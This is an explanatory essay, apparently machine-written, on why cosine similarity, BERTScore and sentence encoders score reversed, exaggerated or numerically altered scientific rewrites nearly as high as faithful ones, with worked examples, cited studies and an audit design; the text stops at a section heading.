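# Why semantic similarity scores miss factual distortion in scientific text rewritten by language models

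## What similarity scores measure and what counts as factual distortion

A semantic similarity score estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Researchers use such scores to check text that a language model has paraphrased, summarised or polished. If the model's version (the rewrite) scores close to 1 against the original (the source), they usually conclude that the rewrite preserves the meaning. In scientific writing that conclusion can be wrong, because a small change in wording can alter a claim while barely changing the score.

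Changing a single qualifier can distort a fact. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, takes a passage about a speck of the mineral ringwoodite "holding roughly 1.5 percent water by weight" and changes "roughly" to "exactly". A true value of 1.49 percent would be consistent with the source but not with the rewrite. The change makes the measurement sound more precise than it was.

A similarity score for such a pair would probably be very high. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a score of 0.96 for two long sentences with a difference of similar size, where funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other. Negating one of the sentences raises the score to 0.98. This single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it raises the question of what the score measures.

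### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, by which a trained model represents a word or a text. The list works like an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows, *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so only their directions count. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. The semantic gap is one minus the similarity score, so a score of 0.96 is a gap of 0.04.

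A sentence encoder produces one embedding for a whole sentence or passage. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) builds on BERT, a language model that gives each word or word fragment its own embedding. By default, Sentence-BERT averages these into a single embedding. Averages taken straight from BERT agreed poorly with human ratings of similarity, so Reimers and Gurevych trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs labeled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. During training, a small classifier predicted the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them. After training, the classifier is removed and sentences are compared by the cosine of their embeddings. The average rank correlation with human ratings rose from about 0.55 to about 0.75.

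The design is fast because the encoder processes each text alone. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT had to process every pair together, and about five seconds with Sentence-BERT. But no step directly compares "roughly" in one text with "exactly" in the other, so any difference between the two claims has to be preserved in the averages. Reimers and Gurevych found a drawback of this kind with arguments about unfamiliar topics, where BERT processing both sentences together beat the separate embeddings by about seven points of correlation.

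Human ratings also matter because encoders are judged by how well they match them. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scale, which runs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent). A pair gets a 4 if unimportant details differ and a 3 if important information differs or is missing. The paper's example of a 2 is "They flew out of the nest in groups" beside "They flew into the nest together." A change like that in a research finding would reverse the result. An encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly would still score the reversed sentence well above an unrelated one, which is correct if the goal is to measure how much meaning two sentences share.

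Correlation with ratings also shows only whether scores rise and fall with human judgment, not what a particular score, such as 0.9, means. According to *Focus On Facts* (2026), which trains an encoder to disregard style and respond to facts, raw cosine scores are poorly calibrated across models, and their order is more informative than their size.

### BERTScore and its narrow range

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced for machine translation and image captions, skips the averaging into one embedding. It keeps an embedding for each word piece and matches each piece in one text to its closest counterpart in the other. Suppose the source has *m* word pieces with embeddings *u*₁ to *u*ₘ, and the rewrite has *n* word pieces with embeddings *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. Then:

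$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le n}\cos(u_i,v_j) \qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{1\le i\le m}\cos(u_i,v_j) \qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall (*R*) measures how closely each piece of the source is matched in the rewrite, and falls when source content has no close counterpart there. Precision (*P*) measures the reverse, and falls when the rewrite contains material with no close counterpart in the source. F1 combines the two and is the figure most users quote.

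BERTScore improves on counting shared words. Given "people like foreign cars", older word-matching scores ranked "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore also captures some word order, because each word's embedding depends on the surrounding sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs built by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore reached 0.685 on these pairs, compared with 0.761 on ordinary question pairs. BLEU, a standard word-matching score, reached 0.527 on the swapped pairs. BERTScore is therefore somewhat sensitive to swapped words, but not enough to rely on for any single pair.

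Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale. The rescaling note published with the BERTScore software reports that scores often fall between 0.85 and 0.95 with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT that the developers recommend for English. The likely cause is the geometry of the embeddings. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the word embeddings of BERT and two other models occupy a narrow cone. In one of them, GPT-2, randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last. Scores rise further because BERTScore uses the best match for each token and because a source and its rewrite share many words.

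For sentence encoders trained for comparison, *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports that cosine similarities between texts and the summaries of other texts have a distribution that peaks near 0, while paraphrases typically score above 0.9. Scales can differ between encoders, so a score of 0.85 can indicate close similarity with one encoder but be unremarkable with another.

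Baseline rescaling makes BERTScore easier to read. The developers pair sentences at random, take the average score *b* of these unrelated pairs, and convert each score *X*:

$$\hat{X}=\frac{X-b}{1-b}$$

After rescaling, an unrelated pair scores near 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the page for the BERTScore software package, gives an example in which a raw F1 of 0.959 is rescaled to 0.759. These figures imply a baseline of about 0.83, which is the raw score to expect from two unrelated English sentences. With that baseline, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.06 after rescaling.

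Rescaling multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor, so it cannot change the order of any two rewrites. If a faithful rewrite and one that reverses the source's claim tie before rescaling, they still tie afterward. Zhang and colleagues present rescaling only as a way to make the scores easier to read.

Removing the shared direction from the embeddings themselves is a more thorough correction, but it doesn't make similarity scores reflect factual accuracy either. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) tried it on short statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, some correct and some flawed. The statements grouped by wording rather than correctness, and the correction made that pattern clearer.

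### Where the scores serve as a check

Researchers often use similarity scores to evaluate summaries. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tested whether different prompts reduce hallucination, meaning content at odds with the text the model received. They used six models and seven prompts to generate 336 summaries of eight yeast-biotechnology abstracts. They scored each summary against its abstract with BERTScore, cosine similarity and four word-matching measures, and treated a closer match as a proxy for less hallucination. Repeating sentences from the abstract in the prompt significantly raised word overlap, even when the researchers picked the sentences at random. The higher overlap could mean that the summaries contained fewer errors, but it could equally mean that the models copied more of the abstract.

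Researchers also use similarity scores to train the models that write summaries. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses a sentence-embedding score to help decide which of two summaries a model should learn to prefer. Because Ye and colleagues consider any single measure unreliable, they keep a pair only if a different type of score ranks the pair the same way.

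Researchers also use similarity scores to confirm that rewritten texts have kept their content before using them in an experiment. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether AI reviewers reward confident prose. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in several styles while keeping the scientific content fixed. To check the content, they matched passages of each original to their closest counterparts in the rewrite, and the average cosines were between 0.997 and 0.999. The low-confidence versions scored 0.998, even though hedges (cautious words such as "appears" or "may") rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words.

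Part of the closeness arises because between 57 and 80 percent of aligned sentences, depending on the style, were identical to the originals. AlignScore, a separate measure of whether one text supports another, was lower for the low-confidence versions, at 0.895, and rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedging and boosting expressions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues distinguish the confidence of the wording from the substantive strength of the claim, and their experiment added hedges deliberately. But someone who reads only the rewrite gets a different impression of how sure the original scientists were.

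*Accurate but Natural?* (2026) applies a similar check to 3,830 texts by Japanese learners of English and their corrected versions. It closely audits the 55 cases with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and concludes that the corrections preserved meaning throughout. An audit of low-scoring cases finds garbled or missing text, but it would miss a changed qualifier because that leaves the score high.

Software can use a fixed threshold to turn the score into a decision. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines a production system that applies a cutoff of 0.4 to a semantic gap to decide whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction. Careful calibration helps only to a limited extent. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) used hand-labelled examples to choose a cutoff of 0.89, the value that best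 balanced wrong acceptances against wrong rejections, but the F1 of the accept-or-reject decisions was still 0.72 out of 1. One faulty extraction scored 0.875, just below the cutoff, even though it replaced a hypothesis about the effect of an alternative option with one about reactions to political conspiracy statements.

### Topic, support and truth

We can ask three questions about a rewrite: whether it is about the same thing as its source, whether the source supports its claims, and whether those claims are true of the world. A high similarity score is decent evidence that the two texts share a topic. A factual distortion is a difference that makes the rewrite claim something its source does not support.

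*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a claim in a summary can be true even if the source does not support it. Several systems summarised a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One summary described his rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor, which the article did not support. Another correctly added that the election was in 2016, though the article did not mention the year. Both summaries were fluent and on topic. Across 500 articles, human annotators found unsupported material in more than 70 percent of the one-sentence summaries, and over 90 percent of the material that came from outside the article was false. Those rates are for 2020 systems, but the distinction between unsupported and false claims still holds.

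Maynez and colleagues would accept true additions that improve a news summary. Such additions are harder to justify in science, where a reader takes the rewrite as a record of what a particular study found. A faithful paraphrase of a mistaken paper repeats the mistake without distorting the paper. Finding that mistake is the job of fact checking, which *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) treats as separate from measuring similarity. It adds that general similarity datasets miss subtler differences between scientific findings.

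Support rests on entailment, the logical relation in which the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. Language researchers often use a looser definition, as in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, where one text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. Under both definitions, entailment can hold in one direction but not the other. For example, "exactly 1.5 percent" entails "roughly 1.5 percent", but "roughly 1.5 percent" does not entail "exactly 1.5 percent".

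Cosine similarity gives the same value whichever text comes first, and swapping the texts in BERTScore exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. Neither cosine similarity nor F1 can therefore distinguish a rewrite that strengthens a claim from one that makes the reverse edit and weakens it. Kaliutau proposes a practical test that depends on direction, which is to look for a situation that the source permits but the rewrite rules out. The 1.49 percent reading is such a situation, and a reader can find it without knowing how much water the mineral actually holds.

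### Kinds of distortion

The invented examples below cover the main ways in which a rewrite can depart from a scientific source.

| Kind of distortion | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | The inhibitor slowed tumour growth in mice. | The inhibitor sped up tumour growth in mice. |
| Changed number or unit | Patients took 5 micrograms a day. | Patients took 5 milligrams a day. |
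| Swapped entity or comparator | The drug outperformed a placebo. | The drug outperformed standard treatment. |
| Widened population | The vaccine prevented infection in adults under 50. | The vaccine prevented infection in adults. |
| Correlation turned into cause | Coffee drinkers had less liver disease. | Coffee reduced liver disease. |
| Changed certainty | The mutation may cause hearing loss. | The mutation causes hearing loss. |
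| Omission | The alloy resists corrosion below 200 °C. | The alloy resists corrosion. |
| Unsupported addition | The survey counted 40 nesting pairs. | The survey counted 40 nesting pairs, a record for the site. |

The kinds of distortion overlap. Dropping "under 50" is an omission that also widens the population, and changing "roughly" to "exactly" keeps the digits but narrows the range of possible values.

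Entailment also doesn't fully capture two of these distortions, omission and certainty distortion. A source can still entail a summary that reports a drug's benefit but drops its side effects, so finding the omission requires checking what the source contains that the summary lacks. Certainty distortion is a change in how confidently a text expresses a claim, and a source may still entail a claim that the rewrite has weakened. If a source states that a mutation causes hearing loss, it arguably entails that the mutation may do so, but a reader of the weaker sentence will think the scientists expressed doubt when they didn't.

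## One trial finding edited in five ways: why the score hardly moves

Suppose a paper reports this invented finding: "In 412 adults with mild hypertension, drug A may reduce systolic pressure by 4 mmHg compared with placebo." Hypertension is high blood pressure, and systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a reading. The table shows five wrong rewrites and one faithful rewrite in different words. The last column gives each version's lexical overlap with the source, measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

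| Change | Rewrite | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Direction reversed | In 412 adults with mild hypertension, drug A may raise systolic pressure by 4 mmHg compared with placebo. | 0.89 |
| 4 changed to 14 | In 412 adults with mild hypertension, drug A may reduce systolic pressure by 14 mmHg compared with placebo. | 0.89 |
| "May" dropped | In 412 adults with mild hypertension, drug A reduces systolic pressure by 4 mmHg compared with placebo. | 0.83 |
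| Population dropped | Drug A may reduce systolic pressure by 4 mmHg compared with placebo. | 0.71 |
| Drug and placebo swapped | In 412 adults with mild hypertension, placebo may reduce systolic pressure by 4 mmHg compared with drug A. | 1.00 |
| Wording only (faithful) | Among 412 adults whose blood pressure was slightly high, the upper reading could fall 4 mmHg further on drug A than on a dummy pill. | 0.21 |

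Every wrong version shares far more words with the source than the faithful version does. Embeddings are meant to represent meaning regardless of wording, and a good model places "dummy pill" close to "placebo". This reduces the faithful version's disadvantage but doesn't necessarily remove it.

### Averaging hides a single edit

BERTScore finds the best match for each word piece and averages the results. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the source has 25 word pieces. In the version with the reversed direction, 24 of them match almost perfectly, at 0.99, and the edited one matches at 0.80:

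$$\frac{24\times 0.99+1\times 0.80}{25}=0.982$$

If the rewrite also has 25 pieces that match in the same way, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.982. If every piece of the faithful version has a good but inexact match at 0.90, that version scores 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.95, the reversed finding would pass and the correct one would fail.

The wrong version still scores higher than the faithful one under harsher assumptions about the edited piece. Even if that piece matched nothing and scored 0, the average would be 0.950. If each changed piece scored 0.80, twelve of the 25 would have to change before the wrong version scored below the faithful one. Baseline rescaling, with a baseline of 0.83, would widen the gap, giving the wrong version about 0.90 and the faithful one about 0.41.

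A match as high as 0.80 between opposites is plausible because models such as BERT learn by predicting hidden words from the surrounding text. Both "reduce" and "raise" fit the gap in "drug A may ___ systolic pressure", and words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar embeddings, even when they have opposite meanings.

BERTScore has an option that gives rare words more weight. If the edited piece counted three times as much as each of the others, the score would still be 0.969. The option would help least with "may", which would get a low weight because it is so common. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, weighting helped a little in some cases and not in others. On pairs with swapped words, it raised BERTScore's result only from 0.685 to 0.693.

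The calculation is simplified because it assumes the edit affects only one piece. In a contextual encoder such as BERT, changing "reduce" to "raise" also alters the embeddings of "may", "systolic" and "pressure". If the similarities for six neighbours fell from 0.99 to 0.95, the score would drop from 0.982 to 0.973. Without these side effects, every word in the swapped version would have an exact match and the score would be 1. The size of the effect varies with the model and the sentence, so the arithmetic shows how averaging works but can't predict a real score.

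Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 29 real sentence encoders in *Sentence Smith*. They took a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a version with one deliberate change in meaning, and counted how often the changed version scored at least as high as the paraphrase. This happened in 31 percent of cases when they replaced a word with its opposite, 29 percent when they added a negation, 21 percent when they swapped roles and 10 percent when they removed a detail. The encoders ranked most pairs correctly, but not reliably enough to confirm that any single sentence had kept its meaning.

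Encoders were much better at telling paraphrases from altered sentences when the paraphrases reused most of the original words. In one collection with such paraphrases, many encoders scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a combined measure of this ability. In the other collection, where the paraphrases were worded more freely, the best encoder scored 0.80 and 27 of the 29 scored below 0.70. Both collections contain general English rather than trial findings, but encoders have the same difficulty with a scientific rewrite in fresh words.

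Averaging word embeddings can hide even a nonsensical word. Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, took 500 excerpts, 46 words long on average, from *Dracula* and a book about computer crime. They replaced one word in each excerpt with either a synonym or a random word. In one excerpt, "good relations" became "right relations" with the synonym and "than relations" with the random word. They averaged the word embeddings of a GPT-style model and compared each version with the original by cosine similarity. The scores for synonyms and for random words had almost identical distributions, about 0.00006 apart.

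Qureshi and colleagues got a much clearer separation with a measure based on the largest change at any single position instead of the average, which supports the view that averaging is part of the problem. Their measure requires both texts to have the same number of word pieces, so it couldn't compare the faithful rewrite with the source. Their result is for embeddings taken straight from a language model, and encoders trained for comparison may do better.

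### Longer texts dilute the edit

With the same illustrative numbers, one edited piece lowers the average by 0.19 divided by the number of pieces. In a passage of 200 word pieces, roughly the size of a short abstract, the score is:

$$\frac{199\times 0.99+1\times 0.80}{200}=0.989$$

The error is as serious as before, but it now lowers the score by about 0.001 instead of 0.008. A user who rounds scores to two decimals would not see the drop.

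Sentence encoders have a related problem. When an encoder averages the parts of a text, the result lies among them, so no single sentence can move it far. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) calls this semantic dilution and reports the same pattern when a model encodes a whole passage at once. In passages of ten sentences, the more the sentences differed in meaning, the further the passage's embedding was from theirs. An abstract varies in this way as it moves from background to methods to results, and its main finding may take up only one sentence.

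Michail, Psychias and colleagues (*ALEE*, 2026) measured how much harder it is to detect an edit in a longer text. They took English texts with translations into other languages and changed the meaning of one English sentence in each. In one example, they changed "The doctor believes the treatment works" to say that the doctor doesn't believe it. An encoder passed if it placed the translation closer to the original English than to the edited version. Across 14 encoders, average accuracy in one collection was 9.4 percent lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4 percent lower for paragraphs. In another collection, it was 16.0 percent lower for paragraphs. Since only one sentence was edited in each text, the extra text alone made the edit harder to detect.

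The test compares texts across languages, so the drop may be larger or smaller when both the source and the rewrite are in English. In it, Michail and colleagues found added negation easier to detect than swapped roles or opposites, but negation was among the hardest edits in the tests by Li and colleagues, so it is too early to rank edits by difficulty in general.

Length also raises the scores of unrelated texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compares randomly paired comments using DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT. The average cosine similarity was 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120, so the gap between unrelated and identical pairs shrank from 0.121 to 0.030. Scores from BGE, a sentence encoder, were lower overall but also rose with length. A cutoff chosen on single sentences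 may therefore be far too lenient for abstracts.

### A measured example

The scores of 0.96 and 0.98 that *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* reports for its grant-funding sentences come from a real encoder, SONAR, which represents each sentence by 1,024 numbers. The original sentence is 44 words long and is administrative rather than scientific. Adding "very well" after "may" produced a semantic gap twice as large as adding "not" did.

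One possible reason is that "very well" adds two words and "not" adds only one, but a single example can't establish that. The sentences with and without "not" also don't strictly contradict each other, since funding that may be available may also not be available, but they give an applicant a different impression of how likely funding is.

SONAR can turn an embedding back into text, and in the same paper the researchers used this to test the effect of small changes to an embedding. They added a small amount of random noise to the embedding of a sentence that put the cost of a regulation at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 to $87 million. They did this ten times and decoded each result. All ten sentences kept the $29 million, but none kept the range. It became "$77–$87 million" in some, "$7.7 million to $8.7 million" in others, and "$7,700 to $8,700" in one.

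The paper presents this as a check that the embeddings are stable, and the sentence did keep its general subject. The result is less reassuring for a dosage or an effect size, since it suggests that sentences with very different figures can have similar embeddings. Some of the errors may come from the decoding step, which isn't exact even without noise. In another test, it changed "at this restaurant" to "in this restaurant".

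### Human ratings give credit for shared content

Similarity tasks give a wrong finding a high score partly by design. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) converts the 0-to-5 scale of the Semantic Textual Similarity tasks to a 0-to-1 scale, on which two texts that differ in important information score 0.6. A rater following this scale might well give 0.6 to the version with 14 mmHg, because the drug, the patients and the outcome are still there.

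Cer and colleagues list sentence pairs that the leading systems of 2017 found difficult. In one pair, a girl is in water "without goggles or a swimming cap" in one sentence and with both in the other. Human raters gave it an average of 3.0, four of the five systems gave it between 4.0 and 4.8, and the fifth gave it 0.1. The raters were much stricter with "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe", which averaged 1.8, but the systems gave that pair between 3.2 and 5.0. Lenient ratings can therefore come from people, as with the goggles pair, but the systems also missed a difference in the canoe pair that people noticed.

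Those systems are old, but researchers kept using the ratings to train and test encoders. Cer and colleagues assembled 8,628 rated pairs into the STS Benchmark, including 5,749 for training. The pairs come from news, captions and online forums, so training on them exposes an encoder to few effect sizes or trial populations. Some earlier Spanish data used an even coarser scale that merged grades 3 and 4, removing the distinction between important and unimportant differences.

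Expert raters don't solve the problem if they use the same scale. For *MedSTS* (2018), a collection of clinical sentence pairs, two clinical experts rated pairs from 0 to 5 using the same definitions. They were presumably better at recognising which details matter to a patient, but the definitions still required a 3 when important details differed.

### Training mostly separates topics

Many encoders learn by contrastive training, in which the model learns to place matching texts close together and other texts further apart. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, describe a common form of it. The model receives a batch of *N* pairs. For a text with embedding *h*ᵢ, the matching text has embedding *h*ᵢ⁺, and the matching texts of all the other pairs serve as negatives, meaning examples that should not match. Training reduces this loss:

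$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_i,h_i^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(h_i,h_j^{+})/\tau}}$$

The loss is small when the true match scores much higher than the negatives. The constant *τ*, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss.

Training with random negatives gives a model little reason to represent fine detail, as an illustrative calculation shows. In a batch of 64 pairs with a temperature of 0.05, suppose the finding about drug A has a cosine of 0.9 with its match and 0.1 with each of the 63 other texts, which are on topics such as football and cookery. The loss is then about 0.000007, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this example. It can reach that loss by recognising the topic, without registering whether the drug raises or reduces blood pressure. If the batch also contained the reversed finding as a negative, with a cosine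 of 0.88, the loss would rise to about 0.51, and the model could reduce it only by separating the two findings.

A negative that closely resembles the true match is called a hard negative. Gao and colleagues took hard negatives from datasets in which people had written, for each given sentence, one sentence that must be true and one that must be false. They used the true sentence as the match and the false one as the hard negative. Adding the hard negatives raised the rank correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark from 84.9 to 86.2 out of 100.

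In another experiment, they trained a comparison model with the false sentences as the *matches*, so that it learned to place contradictory sentences together. It still reached a correlation of 77.6 on that benchmark. A model can therefore do fairly well on the benchmark after learning to treat a claim and its contradiction as similar, which is the opposite of what checking scientific claims requires.

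Training on matching sentence pairs can also make an encoder insensitive to omissions, because a sentence that follows from another can be much less specific. For example, "Drug A may reduce systolic pressure" follows from the full finding but leaves out the size of the effect. Training on such pairs moves the embeddings of the detailed and vague sentences closer together.

Recent encoders vary in the negatives they use:

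- *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian models, trains its encoders on batches of 48 pairs, with the other pairs in the batch as negatives.
- *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) starts in a similar way and later switches to hard negatives, which it selects from texts that rank high in a search.
- *HiNS* (2026), which describes an encoder for searching past conversations, takes 30 percent of its negatives from remarks by another speaker on the same topic in the same conversation.
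- *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish encoder, uses explicit contradictions as hard negatives where it has them, and otherwise uses texts on a similar topic.

Negatives on the same topic prevent a model from relying on topic alone. But these negatives, such as another speaker's remark or another search result, usually differ from the true match in many words. Training includes far fewer pairs of sentences that differ only in a number, such as 4 in one and 14 in the other.

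Models can learn such distinctions when the training data contain them. Zhang and colleagues cite results for a version of BERT that processes two sentences together and classifies them as paraphrases or not. After training on ordinary question pairs, it scored 0.963 on similar pairs but only 0.351 on pairs with swapped words, where chance is 0.5, because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of a paraphrase. When swapped pairs were added to its training, its score on them rose to 0.831. A sentence encoder doesn't compare the two texts directly as this model does, so it may improve less.

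### A symmetric score can't tell stronger from weaker

Better training data can help with reversed directions and wrong numbers, because contradiction works both ways. "Raises" and "reduces" contradict each other, so a symmetric score can be low for the pair. A dropped "may" is different, because the definite claim entails the hedged one but not the reverse.

Cosine similarity gives the same score whether a rewrite removes the hedge or adds it, so any cutoff accepts both rewrites or rejects both, however well the encoder was trained. A user who wants to allow cautious rewrites but block exaggerated ones needs information that the score doesn't contain.

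BERTScore can still rate a rewrite that drops information above a faithful one, even though its precision and recall depend on which text is the source. Suppose a rewrite drops the phrase about the 412 adults, which takes up eight of the source's 25 pieces. If those eight pieces match at only 0.80 and the rest at 0.99, recall falls to 0.929 while precision stays at 0.99. F1 is then 0.959, well above the faithful version's 0.90. A user who checked recall separately would at least have a sign that something is missing.

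Dropping the population makes the finding broader, dropping "may" makes it more certain, and dropping "by 4 mmHg" makes it vaguer and therefore weaker. All three omissions tend to lower recall, so lower recall doesn't show how an omission changed the claim.

Some rating instructions for language models also ignore whether a rewrite exaggerates or understates the original. *MindCopilot* (2026) includes a prompt for rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 10. It is stricter than the older human scale in one respect, since contradictory facts get only 0 to 2. The model must also deduct points for differences in quantity or in words such as "may" and "must". But when one sentence entails the other, the pair usually gets 7 to 9, whichever way the entailment runs, so an exaggerated finding and an understated one can both get an 8.

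Michail and colleagues used an entailment model, rather than similarity scores, to confirm that their edits had changed the meaning. They ran the model in both directions between the original and edited texts, and if each entailed the other, they discarded the pair as a paraphrase. They also discarded pairs in which the model was more than 80 percent confident of entailment in even one direction, because this reduced the number of faulty examples. This rule would probably remove many pairs like "may reduce" and "reduces", so an encoder could do well on their test despite little exposure to lost hedges.

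## Reversed statements: a biomedical test from 2019 and a matched audit from 2026

Contradictory sentences are a natural test of a similarity score because reversing a finding is about the worst error a rewrite can make. Blagec, Xu and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2019). They trained several embedding models on 1.7 million open-access biomedical articles and compared the models' scores with expert ratings of 100 sentence pairs. The best single model's scores had a correlation of 0.819 with the expert ratings. The Jaccard index, which counts shared words, reached 0.751, so a model could do fairly well on this benchmark by tracking the wording alone.

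Blagec and colleagues then created contradictory pairs by hand from a small part of the benchmark. In 13 pairs one sentence negated the other, and in 7 pairs an antonym reversed the meaning. They compared the average cosines of these pairs with those of 11 pairs that the experts had rated highly similar.

| Model | Highly similar pairs | Negated pairs | Antonym pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent2vec | 0.706 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
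| Skip-thoughts | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Paragraph Vector (PV-DM) | 0.652 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Paragraph Vector (PV-DBOW) | 0.568 | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| fastText (CBOW) | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| fastText (skip-gram) | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.989 |

All six models gave the contradictory pairs higher average scores than the pairs that experts considered close in meaning. For negated pairs, the difference ranged from 0.007 to 0.368. The subsets are tiny, and Blagec and colleagues ran no significance test because it would have had little power. The models are also old and don't use the transformer architecture behind BERT and its successors, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Blagec and colleagues urged caution and called for a larger benchmark covering negation, antonyms and mismatched numbers.

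Newer encoders have a similar problem. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which scores text extracted from medical reports, warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may be scored as highly similar. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence with a paraphrase and with its negation, and reports that most general-purpose encoders do not score the paraphrase much higher than the negation.

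In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) tried to find biomedical evidence that contradicts a given answer. Their more complex embedding-based searches reached a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.023. This is the average of one divided by the position of the first correct result, so a search that always put the first contradiction in 43rd place would score about the same. They attribute the failure to embeddings that don't distinguish negated statements from affirmative ones. But searching a large collection is harder than comparing one rewrite with its source, so the score is a poor guide to how often a check on rewrites would fail.

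### Shared wording as a rival explanation

The contradictory pairs in the 2019 test may have scored higher because they shared more words, even if the models did detect the negation. Adding "not" or swapping in an antonym keeps nearly all of the original words, whereas two sentences that independently report the same result usually differ in many. Word overlap is therefore a confounder, a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the result by itself.

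*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Scott Frias, August 2026) measures how much this confounder matters. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal had a lexical overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for a faithful restatement in fresh words. This difference comes from how people write, so a researcher who collects ordinary examples will reproduce it unintentionally. It affected Frias's own first collection, written by hand, in which two groups that should have had equal overlap averaged 0.721 and 0.520.

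The experiment by Li and colleagues on 29 encoders shows the same influence. Paraphrases in the collection where encoders did well averaged 0.9 in word similarity to the originals, compared with 0.4 in the harder collection. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, scored 0.97 out of 1 on the first collection and 0.54 on the second, although the same five kinds of edit produced the altered sentences in both.

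### Four versions of each text

To separate meaning from wording, Frias had a model generate four variants of each original text. Two kept the original's decision and two reversed it. In each pair, one variant kept most of the wording and the other changed nearly all of it. The table illustrates this with a clinical instruction from the audit, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." The variants in the table are invented, and the figures in brackets are their lexical overlap with the instruction.

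| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the trial drug from every participant who reports chest tightness. (0.69) | If someone's chest feels tight, give them no more doses. (0.05) |
| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness. (0.69) | If someone's chest feels tight, give them their usual dose. (0.05) |

Comparing the two rows within a column shows whether the decision affects a score, and comparing the two columns within a row shows whether the wording does. A naive test compares the bottom left cell with the top right one, so both factors change at once.

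The audit covers two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are the same, and deciding whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task has ten originals with four variants each, for a total of 80 pairs. For each original, the procedure matched the overlap of same-decision and opposite-decision variants without using any encoder, so the pairs couldn't favour a particular one. Frias then scored the pairs with nine encoder configurations based on seven models, some of which ran with two settings.

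The main measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-decision pair, with score *s*₊, ranks above a randomly chosen opposite-decision pair, with score *s*₋, where a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{+}>s_{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{+}=s_{-})$$

Ten pairs of each kind give 100 comparisons, so an AUROC of 0.81 means the faithful variant scored higher in 81 of them, if there were no ties. A value of 1 means every faithful variant scored above every reversal, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the opposite of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cutoff. For most of the results, Frias used a stratified version that compares only pairs with the same level of overlap, so that differences in wording can't determine the result.

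### What encoders detect when overlap is equal

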